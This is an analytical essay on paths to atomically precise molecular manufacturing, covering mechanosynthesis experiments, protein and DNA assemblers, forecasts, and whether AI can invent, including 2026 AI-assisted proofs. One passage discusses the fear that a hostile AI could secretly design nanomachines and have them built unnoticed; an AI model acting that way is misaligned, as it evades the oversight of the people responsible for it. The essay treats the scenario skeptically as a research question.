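The best tool for making stiff molecular machines would be a stiff molecular machine, so whoever builds the first one will have to use a worse tool. Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, point out a similar problem in older industries: blacksmiths could not have built a car, however much science they knew. People had to repeatedly use crude tools to make better ones until they had machine tools. Even a small shortfall can stop a project. In the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a physicist recalls an advanced chip project of the early 1980s that needed a German company to cool its glass lenses slowly enough to make them accurate, which the company could not do.

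*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends designing the assembler first, then a simpler machine that could build it, and so on down to something a laboratory can make today. Merkle compares these intermediate machines to base camps on a mountain.

The detailed plans start from either scanning probe microscopes or self-assembling molecules. A scanning probe microscope can already put carbon where an operator wants it, but it is a large machine that works on one spot at a time. Protein and DNA molecules assemble themselves in huge numbers, but they are soft. Drexler and Pamlin write that in 2013 a scanning probe typically made one structure of 100 to 1,000 atoms, while a self-assembly experiment could typically make more than a trillion structures of over a million atoms each.

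### Starting from the microscope

The Nanofactory Collaboration chose to work in diamond from the beginning and regarded softer materials as a detour. Its plan has four stages: build diamond parts by mechanosynthesis, assemble them under computer control, run vast numbers of assembly lines in parallel, and combine those lines into a factory. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to see commercial factories by 2030. It based this timetable on what it called ideal funding, $1 million to $5 million a year for the first five years. The group now describes its long-term goal in the past tense.

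The first stage is still incomplete. The group's list of technical challenges includes experimental milestones. The first four are removing a hydrogen atom, adding one, placing a carbon pair, and doing two or more reactions at the same site, preferably all on diamond. The Ottawa company has achieved versions of three of these on silicon, with some help from voltage pulses. The later milestones are building a new structure on diamond by a repeatable sequence, making a solid three-dimensional part, and making a part with curved, strained walls.

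To get that far, a microscope would need to leave the workpiece, fetch a new tool and return to the same place. The Nanofactory Collaboration asks for a positioning system that can travel a thousandth of a millimetre and come back to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of where it started. It also estimates that, in a typical laboratory vacuum, an exposed reactive site lasts about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule hits it. That is long enough for one reaction, but a workpiece with a thousand exposed sites would lose about one every second. Cooling the apparatus with liquid helium greatly reduces these losses, because most stray gases freeze onto the walls.

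Speed is a harder problem. A microscope that placed one carbon pair every second, without pauses or mistakes, would need about four months to place the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal assembler. At one pair a minute, it would need 19 years. The builder therefore has to start with a much smaller machine or use many tips at once.

The plan becomes vague at about this point. Finished parts have to come off the surface they were built on, so the list suggests building them on small piers or a base that dissolves, then picking them up with grippers, but it includes no gripper design. For the parallel stage, it mainly calls for "analysis and proposals". Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* page lists a fuller research proposal, written in 2008, and two surveys of the necessary equipment, none of which they published until 2025. A successor plan, Philip Turner's *A Nanofactory Roadmap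 2* (2025), has two phases of experiments, one of commercialisation and three of design software. It aims partly to narrow the uncertainty about how many tips have to work in parallel and how fast each can go. An experimenter could use these documents to choose next year's work, but they don't explain how to get from one microscope to a million.

### What the ribosome proves

Every cell contains a working example of the protein route, the ribosome. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid, one of twenty kinds, to a growing protein chain. In bacteria it adds roughly 15 to 20 amino acids a second and gets about one in several thousand wrong. The bacterial ribosome has about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, which can assemble themselves in a test tube, according to the National Academies review.

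The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow a program, make precise products and supply parts for more machines like itself. It also shows that the parts of such a machine can assemble themselves without another machine, as long as someone can make them.

The ribosome is much weaker evidence for stiff machinery. It repeats one kind of bond to make a chain, which then folds on its own. It doesn't place parts at chosen points in three-dimensional space. The folded protein keeps its shape mainly through weak attractions, although Drexler and Pamlin note that protein structures can have mechanical properties similar to those of epoxy or acrylic. Cells also grow hard minerals, as in shell and bone, but they don't make molecular machines out of them.

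The ribosome is also far too inaccurate for an assembler. It makes one error per 3,000 amino acids, so a chain of 300 comes out perfect about 90 percent of the time. That is good enough for a cell, which can destroy faulty chains, but the minimal assembler was supposed to make only one error in 100 million operations.

### A soft first machine

Protein is too soft for placing single atoms on diamond. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, proposed a first machine that handles larger pieces. It is a box 50 to 100 nanometres wide, made of protein or DNA, with sliding platforms that move a tool over a workpiece much as a 3D printer moves its nozzle. It works in liquid, and its building blocks are about 1 nanometre across. One cycle has four steps:

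1. The platforms bring a catalytic tool to a chosen site on the workpiece, where it removes a protective chemical cap.
2. The tool uncaps every other site that should receive the same kind of block.
3. The operator adds a solution of those blocks, which drift to the uncapped sites and bond there.
4. The operator changes the solution and repeats the cycle with another kind of block.

The chemist prepares the blocks in advance and the liquid delivers them, so the machine only has to move the tool. Because the machine never holds a block, it avoids the germanium tool's main problem, which was letting go.

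Large blocks also make up for the softness. If neighbouring sites are 1 nanometre apart, the tool uncaps the wrong one only if heat pushes it about that far. Drexler calculates that a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre would be enough, a hundredth of that of his diamond arm. The formula used earlier for that arm gives a typical displacement of 0.13 nanometres at room temperature. A displacement of 1 nanometre, eight times as large, has a probability below one in 10¹⁴.

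The motors would run on light. Rows of azobenzene, a molecule that changes shape when it absorbs light, could line a sliding surface and shift the slider's most stable positions. Flashing red and then green would move the slider one step, and reversing the order would move it back. Other pairs of colours would drive the other two directions. Each molecule contributes an energy of only about kT, so hundreds have to act together, and a few failures would do little harm. The numbers look plausible, since about 75 molecules would provide the required stiffness if each created a smooth dip kT deep that repeated every 5 nanometres, although the frame would have to be stiffer than that.

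In 2015 Drexler wrote that people still had to develop the motors, the frame with its moving interfaces, and the matching sets of blocks and tools. Researchers have since made DNA devices with some of the same functions. In 2022 a group led by Hendrik Dietz in Munich reported a DNA motor that turned at up to 250 revolutions a minute. In 2023 Feng Zhou, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that picks up parts, folds to align them, welds them under ultraviolet light, releases the product and returns to its starting shape. It could also copy itself from prepared DNA pieces. The robot is close to a small assembly machine, but it makes a few fixed products by folding, while Drexler's printer would have to reach any site on command.

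The idea of a printer has remained popular. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) lists it as the first architecture and considers both placing blocks directly and activating selected sites.

### From blocks to atoms

The printer would still be a long way from an assembler. At a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre, its tool would be more than 0.1 nanometres off target about 44 percent of the time, so it couldn't do the reactions that build diamond. Drexler expects each generation of machines to build a better one, with smaller blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials, but he doesn't specify the machines between the printer and the assembler.

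Drexler and Pamlin describe a route in stages. Today's chemistry and biotechnology lead to self-assembled structures, and then to artificial machines that work somewhat like ribosomes. Later machines place smaller reactive pieces to make ceramics, metals and semiconductors, and large arrays of these machines eventually form factories. Drexler and Pamlin think the ribosome-like machines are within reach of current self-assembly methods, but say that the later ones need better components. They also argue that the advanced machines are easier to analyse than the early ones, because stiff parts under direct control behave more predictably than floppy ones. That is probably right, and it explains why the literature describes the beginning and end of this route in much more detail than the middle, but it doesn't make the middle stages easier to build.

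One possible route is to use proteins as templates on which harder materials grow. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to launch a programme of about £50 million on this in February 2026. The programme aims to produce better optical fibres, filters and magnets rather than assemblers, but it needs some of the same abilities. Ivan Jayapurna writes in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that engineers cannot yet program proteins to form large structures with several functions or to control how minerals grow. The minimum target for roughness where protein meets mineral is under 10 nanometres. The stretch target is under 1 nanometre, a limit still more than six times the length of a bond in diamond. The programme has not yet set a target for how often proteins take their correct places, because it has not settled on a way to measure this.

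### What AI protein design has changed

Drexler argues that AI has removed the first obstacle on this route. A DuPont biologist quoted by the Foresight Institute said that in the 1950s, working out the structure of a single protein could take a whole career. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most such structures in minutes, and related systems propose new proteins with a chosen shape. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* concludes that the path he described in 1981 is open again after 40 disappointing years. He concedes that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several generations of materials and devices still to come. He expects design to remain the bottleneck and the pace of progress to depend on AI.

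The evidence for the first part of this argument is strong. *Simplifying nanoscale design with regular protein building blocks* (2024), from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, describes a kit of standard protein parts. Timothy Huddy, one of the project's leaders, had been a machinist and wanted protein design to be more about numbers and dimensions. In 2025 the same group reported AI-designed enzymes that cut ester bonds, with structures that matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres. Cutting an ester is a common way to remove a chemical cap, so these enzymes are similar to the tool that Drexler's printer needs. Designers are also working on proteins that move. Encode's profile of Jude Wells describes a method for building in switches that are triggered when something binds to the protein, starting with enzymes meant to detect heart attacks.

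Speed may be a problem, but designed enzymes are now close enough to the required rate that it doesn't look like a fundamental barrier. Drexler tentatively suggested that a gram of printers might make a gram of product a day, which would require each printer to add about nine blocks a second. To leave fewer than one site in a million capped, the tool has to stay at each site for about 14 times its average reaction time, so it must be able to carry out at least 120 reactions a second. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute reported a fully computer-designed enzyme that carried out a standard test reaction 30 times a second. The printer would need a different reaction, but it could still be useful at a slower speed.

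Assembly looks like a bigger problem than the design of single proteins. Drexler and Pamlin reported in 2013 that more than 10 percent of DNA frames 100 nanometres across typically had visible defects. If an operator drives a trillion printers with the same flashes of light, the products of the faulty printers will mix with the rest. The operator would have to remove the faulty printers first or sort the products afterwards. Jayapurna regards this kind of large-scale assembly as the next frontier, and notes that AI has solved the problem of predicting static protein structures, but that how proteins move and assemble is still an open field.

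Drexler is right that AI has reopened the route, but "unblocked" is too strong a word for anything beyond the first stage. A catalogue of accurate parts makes the printer much easier to attempt, but it helps less with the later machines, whose materials no one has yet made with a protein tool.

### Forecasts

People who have studied these routes disagree by more than two centuries about when they will succeed.

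| Forecast | Implied date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | about 2016 | Successive generations of molecular machines |
| Freitas and Merkle, 2004 | 2014–2024 | Their own judgement of the development work |
| Freitas, early 2010s | early 2030s | 20 years of research costing about $1 billion |
| Hanson, 2013 | 2076–2256 | Share of the distance covered since 1986 |
| A computational physicist, 2023 | after 2083 | Lack of progress on the first step |

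Drexler's forecast is usually quoted as thirty years, the middle of the ten-to-fifty-year range he gave in *Engines of Creation*. In a 1993 prediction preserved by Elon University, he also said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". Transistors kept shrinking, but printing smaller ones did not give anyone a way to position molecules. The thirty-year forecast seems to have assumed that some government would pursue the staged plan as a major project, and none did.

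The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but sees no argument for expecting the technology soon. His *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) guesses that the world had made 10 to 30 percent of the necessary progress in 27 years, without speeding up, and so had one to three centuries left. His figures actually give 63 to 243 years, which is slightly shorter. The percentage is the weak part of the estimate, since Hanson gives no way to measure it and asks experts for better estimates. His method also assumes steady progress, while the protein route barely advanced for decades and then advanced very quickly.

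The physicist's estimate of at least sixty years was based on researchers' failure to place even one carbon pair on diamond, and applied only if research continued at its 2023 rate. The images of bare diamond and the Ottawa company's work on silicon have since made part of this reasoning out of date. Neither goes beyond the Collaboration's first stage, so the estimate may still be about right, but it deserves less confidence than it did in 2023.

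Freitas's estimate, given in the Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years?*, is hard to judge because it depended on money that never arrived.

### Why it has taken so long

Supporters often blame the delay on a lack of money or organisation. According to *Nanotechnology's spring* in Works in Progress, the engineer J. Storrs Hall thinks a decade or two of urgent work could transform industry. Critics suspect that the science is harder than Drexler thought.

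Lack of money is a good explanation for much of the delay on the microscope route. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its focused work, including donated time and equipment, at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, or $3.8 million in total. At that average rate, spending the billion dollars in Freitas's estimate would take about 2,600 years. The Ottawa company's progress with steady private and government support also suggests that some of the early experiments were delayed by the lack of a well-equipped team.

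But funding was not enough for the one attempt on diamond that received it. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* announced five years of support for Moriarty's project, but the imaging problem stopped the work in its first year. A larger programme might have kept a second team on that problem, but it would still have had to solve it, and the published images of bare diamond came 16 years after the grant began.

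The history of protein design is stronger evidence that the science was hard. Drug companies and governments spent heavily on understanding proteins for reasons unrelated to assemblers. Reliable design still took about 40 years and depended on new AI methods, so more money for Drexler's programme would probably not have sped this up much.

Organisation matters most for the intermediate steps. Drexler and Pamlin argue that universities reward the discovery of new structures and effects, while a working machine needs groups to make parts that fit together. They contrast this with the chip industry, where companies coordinate the development of each generation of tools. Jayapurna similarly complains that protein assembly falls between the funders of medicine, biomanufacturing, living materials and inorganic materials. His *BBNs Towards Universal Fabricators* invites applicants to start research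 organisations modelled on BBN, the contractor that built key equipment for the forerunner of the internet. Private investors probably won't fund this work, since it could take longer than they are willing to wait and the first assemblers would help competitors build better ones.

ARIA's programme should provide some evidence about which explanation is right for the protein route. It pays teams specifically to solve the assembly problem, and its first phase lasts three years. If they fail despite the money and coordination, the case that unsolved science is the obstacle will be much stronger.

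## Which missing steps call for invention

Some unsolved scientific problems can be solved without invention. The work remaining before a first assembler can be built is of four kinds: searching among known designs, predicting reactions by calculation, running experiments to find faults, and originating new methods or concepts. Only the last is invention. If the other three were enough, an AI that can't invent could do all the thinking an assembler requires, given access to a laboratory, and building one would not take an inventive AI.

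### Four kinds of work

Choosing the parts of a molecular tool is mostly a search. A chemist who starts from a cage with three legs can vary the atom that holds the carbon, the length of the legs and the group at the tip. Four atoms, three lengths and ten groups would give 120 candidates, all within familiar chemistry. Blue and colleagues changed only the atom and the legs to turn a tool that places carbon into one that removes silicon.

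Before making any of the 120, the chemist would like to predict which bond will break when the tool withdraws. Adding up bond energies can give the wrong answer, as silicon removal shows. Three bonds hold a surface silicon atom in place, each with an energy of about 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts. Their total is at least 6.5, more than the 5.2 that binds the carbon pair to the original tool. By that sum, the tool should lose its carbon before it pulls out any silicon, yet silicon atoms often came out. Blue and colleagues point out that the three bonds can break one after another, and each is weak on its own. The chemist therefore has to calculate the whole path of the reaction to predict which bond will break.

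Other problems can be solved only by experiment. Barrera and colleagues had to find out how to heat and shape the silicon points on their chips. Thirty seconds at 1,100 °C left lumps tens of nanometres high, while two minutes at 1,200 °C left a clean terrace. Points about ten times as tall as they were wide collapsed into the chip within a minute at 1,200 °C. Known physics explained the collapse, which comes from the same instability that breaks a thin stream of water into drops, but the team had to heat the points to find the problem. They settled on points about one and a half times as tall as they were wide.

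Checking reactions as fast as a molecular arm performs them may require a new method. The arm would need to detect a misplaced atom within about a microsecond and then correct it, and microscope imaging is far too slow for that. A search can't find a faster method until someone has an idea of which possibilities to search.

### Engineering and discovery

In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that assemblers mainly need engineering, and that engineering is foreseeable in a way that science is not. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery, because knowing it in advance would mean having already made it. An engineer only has to show that a device will work well enough. A bridge designer needs to know that the stress in a cable will stay below the stress that would snap it, but doesn't need the exact value of either. Drexler also notes that scientists predicted the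 quality of Voyager's pictures of Saturn's rings while the spacecraft's cameras were still drawings, but could not predict what the pictures would show.

Drexler later called this kind of design work exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his comparison with rockets, whose physics was well understood in the early twentieth century, before anyone had the metalworking and engineering skills to build large ones. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, he describes unspecified details as "adjustable engineering options, not scientific uncertainty". In another extract there, he says that one working design can validate an engineering concept, however many earlier versions failed. The carbon-placing tools support that claim, since one germanium tool usually failed in the 2004 simulation and another worked in the laboratory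 in 2026.

Drexler's best historical case is Leonardo da Vinci, who drew ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone used them. Those drawings were sound because Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, but his flying machines could not have worked because nobody yet understood aerodynamics. Drexler concludes that foresight is reliable where the basic laws are known, and that the basic laws governing molecules are known.

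But the three centuries also show that a sound design can exist long before anyone knows how to make it. In 1883 the German mechanic Friedrich Fischer built a machine that ground steel balls to a uniform size and roundness, which made good bearings cheap. Nothing in Leonardo's drawings suggested that machine. Drexler concedes in the same chapter that physicists of the mid-1950s could see that microcircuits were possible, but that foreseeing how people would make them "would have been impossible", because manufacture came to depend on many particular techniques. The National Research Council's committee made much the same objection to assemblers in 2006.

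Drexler argues that assemblers should be easier to build than precise steel machines because atoms come ready-made and identical. Atoms do, but joining them reliably is still difficult. The same carbon-placing tool was much less reliable on bare silicon than on a prepared surface, even though the atoms were equally uniform in both cases.

Much of the disagreement comes from where people draw the line. Drexler draws it at new knowledge about nature, which he says nobody can foresee. De Mestral's hook-and-loop fastener and Fischer's grinding machine needed no such knowledge, so by that standard they count as engineering. But each was a new method, and therefore inventive in the sense that matters here. Assemblers could likewise need invention even if Drexler is right that they need no new physics.

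### How far calculation can go

The equations of quantum mechanics determine how any reaction will go, so in principle a computer could replace the experiments. But an exact calculation would take too long, because it has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the orbitals, the regions they can occupy. Adamantane, the small cage these tools are built around, has 56 bonding electrons and, in the crudest description, 56 orbitals. That allows about 6 × 10³¹ arrangements. A supercomputer that counted a billion billion of them every second would take nearly two million years.

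Chemists therefore use approximations. The usual one for mechanosynthesis is density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their separate arrangements. The computation it requires rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms require about a thousand times as much. For a more accurate method called coupled cluster, computation rises with the seventh power, so the same increase in atoms requires ten million times as much.

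Programs can lower these exponents by treating interactions between distant electrons approximately, since distant electrons hardly affect one another. In 2013 Frank Neese's group used this shortcut to apply coupled cluster to a whole small protein with 644 atoms. Such methods work best on ordinary, stable molecules, though. Mechanosynthesis stretches bonds until they break, and half-broken bonds are among the hardest things to calculate.

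Even a calculation that is practical to run may not be accurate enough. Cowie and colleagues put the two competing bonds of the carbon-placing tool within 0.06 electronvolts of each other, and Blue and colleagues put them within 0.03, while density functional theory can easily be wrong by 0.1. Cooling doesn't solve this problem. At 4 kelvin, even 0.03 electronvolts is more than 80 times kT, so if the bond energies alone decided the outcome, the tool would do the same thing almost every time, but the chemist still wouldn't know in advance what it would do.

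A designer can often get round this by choosing reactions with a wide margin. When Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium with carbon, the calculated energy of the bond holding the carbon pair to the tool rose to 5.49 electronvolts, 0.3 more than that of its bond to silicon. That margin is about three times a typical error, and the new tool never left its carbon behind. This is Drexler's bridge-cable argument applied to chemistry, and it works. But requiring a wide margin leaves fewer usable reactions, and nobody knows whether there would still be enough to build bearings and gears.

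By 2026 machine learning had greatly reduced the computing time these calculations needed. A neural network learns from many quantum calculations to predict the forces on atoms without solving for the electrons. In May 2025 Meta and its collaborators released a training set called OMol25, with more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took about six billion processor hours, some 60,000 times as many as the 2006 study of the germanium tool. Networks trained on such data can run about 10,000 times faster than the quantum method they approximate.

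Meta's UMA model, for example, can simulate 1,000 atoms on one graphics processor at about 16 steps a second, with each step covering about a millionth of a billionth of a second. A run as long as the simulated withdrawals of 2004 would take about a minute, so a chemist could repeat it thousands of times instead of five. But simulating an arm movement that lasts a microsecond would take about two years, and simulating a microscope movement that lasts a millisecond would take about two thousand. Chemists can avoid most of that computing time by calculating the energy barriers directly, provided they have thought of all the barriers that matter.

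Accuracy has improved less than speed. A network that learns from density functional theory also learns its errors. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tried to reduce those errors with Skala, a version of density functional theory that learned part of its formula from more accurate calculations. Its average error was about 0.05 electronvolts on a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. That is very good, but the error is still at least as large as the energy difference between the two bonds in the carbon-placing tool, and a tool pulling on a crystal surface is harder to model than a small molecule. The new methods make it practical to screen thousands of tools and discard most of them, but it isn't yet safe to skip testing the rest.

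### Designing without experiments

Some people expect that a far more capable mind could skip the laboratory work. The question matters to those who fear that a hostile AI would design nanomachines in secret and have them built before anyone noticed. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a post by a computational physicist, examined that fear and set off a long argument about how much an AI could work out without a laboratory.

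Those who think it possible say that human failure is weak evidence against it. A superhuman mind might find patterns in existing data that people have missed, invent better approximations, or use only a narrow range of materials for which simple rules hold. It could also choose designs that would work whichever plausible theory of the details is correct. One participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists with perfect memories, a billion years to think, 10³⁰ computer operations and practically no experiments, and gave them about a 40 percent chance of success.

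One person on the opposing side runs a company trying to build Drexler's technology, so he has no wish to call it impossible. He replied that no amount of thought will tell you how many fingers a person is holding up behind their back. The comparison is only partly fair, because known equations determine what a given set of atoms will do, while nothing public determines the number of fingers. It works much better for facts about a particular apparatus. Barrera and colleagues found that only some of their molecules gave good images of a hydrogen-covered chip, and they don't know why. A very clever designer might list every possible cause and still not know which one applied in Ottawa.

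Protein folding is the obvious precedent for solving a problem by computation, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had already measured. By comparison, the three main papers from the Ottawa company report a total of 763 reactions, all on silicon and with only two kinds of tool. Calculations can supply more examples, but these will contain the errors of the method that produced them.

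Those errors are serious because the job has so many steps. Freitas and Merkle's set of nine tools involves 328 reaction steps. If a designer predicted each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting every step right would be about 4 percent. A designer with a laboratory would have a much easier task, because only about three steps would be wrong and testing would reveal which. Without any tests, the designer would need to predict each step correctly about 99.8 percent of the time to have a better than even chance of getting them all right.

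Drexler suggested in 1986 that engineers could leave wide margins and prepare alternative designs, so that many systems "will work when first built". Wide margins would make each prediction more accurate. Alternative designs help only if someone runs an experiment to see which of them work.

It seems very unlikely that anyone could design a first assembler without experiments, but better prediction could greatly reduce the number needed. The less an AI can experiment, the more it has to invent. With 10³⁰ operations, the imagined scientists could not count even 2 percent of adamantane's electron arrangements, so they would have to invent much better approximations. An AI with a good laboratory could run the reaction instead.

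### Was inverted-mode STM an invention?

The Ottawa company's microscope technique, which uses a flat probe and sharp molecules on the sample, is the clearest recent case of a new method removing an obstacle to building an assembler.

Nearly every ingredient was already available. Heating silicon to 1,200 °C to clean it is routine. Chemists had broken carbon–iodine bonds with electrons from a microscope tip by 2000 and made a three-legged molecule from an adamantane cage by 2006. Barrera and colleagues cite earlier groups that used small chips as probes, some with built-in heating, although those groups generally did not heat them to around 1,200 °C or aim for a crystalline tip. Joachim Welker and Franz Giessibl had also used a molecule on the sample to look at the probe in 2012, when they imaged the end of their microscope's tip with a carbon monoxide molecule standing on copper.

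On that evidence, someone could fairly call the technique a combination of known parts. Reversing an arrangement is also a standard trick, and the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller listed "the other way round" among forty principles that inventors use. A non-inventive AI could apply all forty to every instrument in a laboratory and would eventually propose a microscope with its probe and sample reversed.

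It would also propose thousands of useless arrangements and would have to recognise the good one. That is harder than it looks in hindsight, because the reversed microscope became useful only with the right molecule, the right chip and the new aim of building on the probe instead of the sample. Barrera and colleagues describe control over both sides of the gap as a longstanding challenge. The separate techniques had existed for years, so the lack of an earlier solution suggests that the combination wasn't obvious. This isn't strong evidence, though, because few laboratories were attempting mechanosynthesis.

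The technique is best described as a modest invention. It was new but needed no new theory, and an AI that was good at judging combinations might have found it. It made a large amount of searching and testing possible, and much of the later progress was ordinary work on surfaces and tools.

### Where invention seems necessary

The missing steps can be sorted on the same basis, but only provisionally. Nobody can prove that a step needs invention, because someone may later find a clever way to do it by combining known parts.

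| Missing step | Work it most plausibly needs |
|---|---|
| Tools for more elements and for curved parts | Search, calculation and testing |
| Repeating the silicon results on diamond and at room temperature | Experiment and fault-finding |
| An atom-by-atom design of the arm, its mount and its motor | Search and calculation, then testing |
| A soft printer made of protein or DNA | Combining known devices, then fault-finding |
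| Running many microscope tips at once | Combination, possibly invention |
| Checking and correcting reactions at full speed | Probably invention |
| The machines between a soft printer and a diamond-building arm | Probably invention |
| Growing one working fabricator into a factory | Mostly labour |

Running many tips at once looks less mysterious than it did. In the 2000s IBM's Millipede project built a data-storage chip with 4,096 microscope tips, and Barrera and colleagues made a test array of silicon points about four thousandths of a millimetre apart. Every point they examined had a clean, flat top after heating. At that spacing, a square millimetre would hold about 60,000 points. But the array doesn't solve the problem of lining up each point with its own molecule to within a fraction of an atom's width. If every point needs its own positioning system, existing actuators may be too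 large, in which case someone will have to invent another way to do it.

Fast checking could also be easier than it seems. A molecular arm might press a feeler against each new atom and detect whether the feeler stopped at the right height. But the machine would still need a way to read such a tiny movement in under a microsecond, and a reaction to undo each likely mistake. The published designs mostly avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are extremely rare.

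The middle of the protein route is the strongest case for invention, because nobody has specified its materials, reactions or machines. Searching requires candidates and calculating requires specified reactions, so neither can start yet. Using a microscope to build the first stiff machine directly would bypass those stages, but it would depend much more on running many tips and checking their work.

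## Whether AI can do inventive science

If some of those steps need invention, an AI can take them only if it can invent. In the 2025 passage that Demski quotes, Cole Wyeth's case against language models was that they "have never done anything important" and had made no new connection in any area of science, despite having memorised more than any human could.

Demski asked readers for counterexamples and offered a second-hand one. A chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work asked a language model, which explained the likely fault and suggested a change of setup that fixed it. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist searched for its source, but found none. This is thin evidence, because the story was a rumour and a failed search doesn't prove that the idea was missing from the model's training text. When a reader complained that any example can be argued away, Wyeth said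 that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

A more principled argument, roughly Zahavy's point about Einstein, is that AI predicts well within a framework of ideas but doesn't replace the framework. A system trained on centuries of astronomical records could predict eclipses extremely well without forming the idea that mass curves space. The argument is plausible for a system that only learns to continue human text. It is weaker for the models of 2026, because developers also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model rewarded for every proof a checker accepts can learn methods that no one has written down.

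"AI can't invent" might mean that it never will, that it hasn't yet, or that it does so too rarely to depend on. One clear invention would refute the first two claims, while the third depends on a success rate. Some people set a higher bar and ask for ideas that humans couldn't have. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is quoted in The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* as having seen no evidence that AI could generate such ideas and not expecting any soon. But invention doesn't require superhuman ideas, as human inventions like de Mestral's fastener show.

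### What was new in the 2026 proofs

Wyeth's claim failed by his own standard in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved two of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and computer science. But a proof of an open conjecture can still be a clever combination of known techniques, which is what a non-inventive AI would produce, so someone has to read the proof to tell whether it is inventive.

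One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists have read. The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would make the prime numbers about as evenly spread as they could be. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that those zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can occur. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one used none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

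That is evidence against the AI as an inventor, but it also gives us reason to doubt that experts can tell in advance where invention is needed. If number theorists misjudged a problem they had studied for over a century, it could easily be wrong to think that fast error-checking or the middle of the protein route "probably" needs invention.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released the same day, looks very different. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules, where each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, finding a solution that satisfies just 1 percent of the rules can be intractably hard, even when some solution satisfies 99 percent. Proofs in this area write each variable's value in a redundant code, so that a few random checks will expose a false answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity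 theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the manuscript the night it was released. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found it horribly written, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction unlike either of the codes she would have expected.

This was her first impression of a text she found confusing, but few people are better placed to recognise a known code, and a new code counts as a new method. Human mathematicians were producing similar work at the time. Huxiu's *Seven Years of Work at Risk of Being Overtaken by AI* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker statement three weeks before OpenAI's release. Their proof also used a new code. So the AI's invention, if it holds up as one, was the kind a good research group produces.

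The proof that VP ≠ VNP is harder to classify. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, and the resulting cancellations allow a fast calculation. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, so that for an n × n table the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's model proved that it grows at least as fast as

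2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n whatever k is.

Lance Fortnow outlines the argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases by adapting Volker Strassen's earlier theory. A standard argument about matrix rank handles one case, and diagonalisation, the old technique of constructing something that differs from every item on a list, handles the other. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, saw much the same pattern in OpenAI's separate proof, released a few hours later, which uses a "highly nontrivial" compression step and then diagonalisation. Neither proof uses the programme of advanced geometry that mathematicians had built largely for this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same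 Day*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond earlier techniques. The main ingredients have familiar names, and any real novelty is probably in the compression step, which experts had barely begun to understand.

The most famous result of the year is the least informative about whether AI can invent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks that finished without errors, so the proof is correct. But two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's own 265-page readable version still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove. *After the heroes*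 (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody can say whether the proof contains a new concept until someone understands why the theorem is true.

The proof was also joint work. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge seems to have chosen the direction, at least at first.

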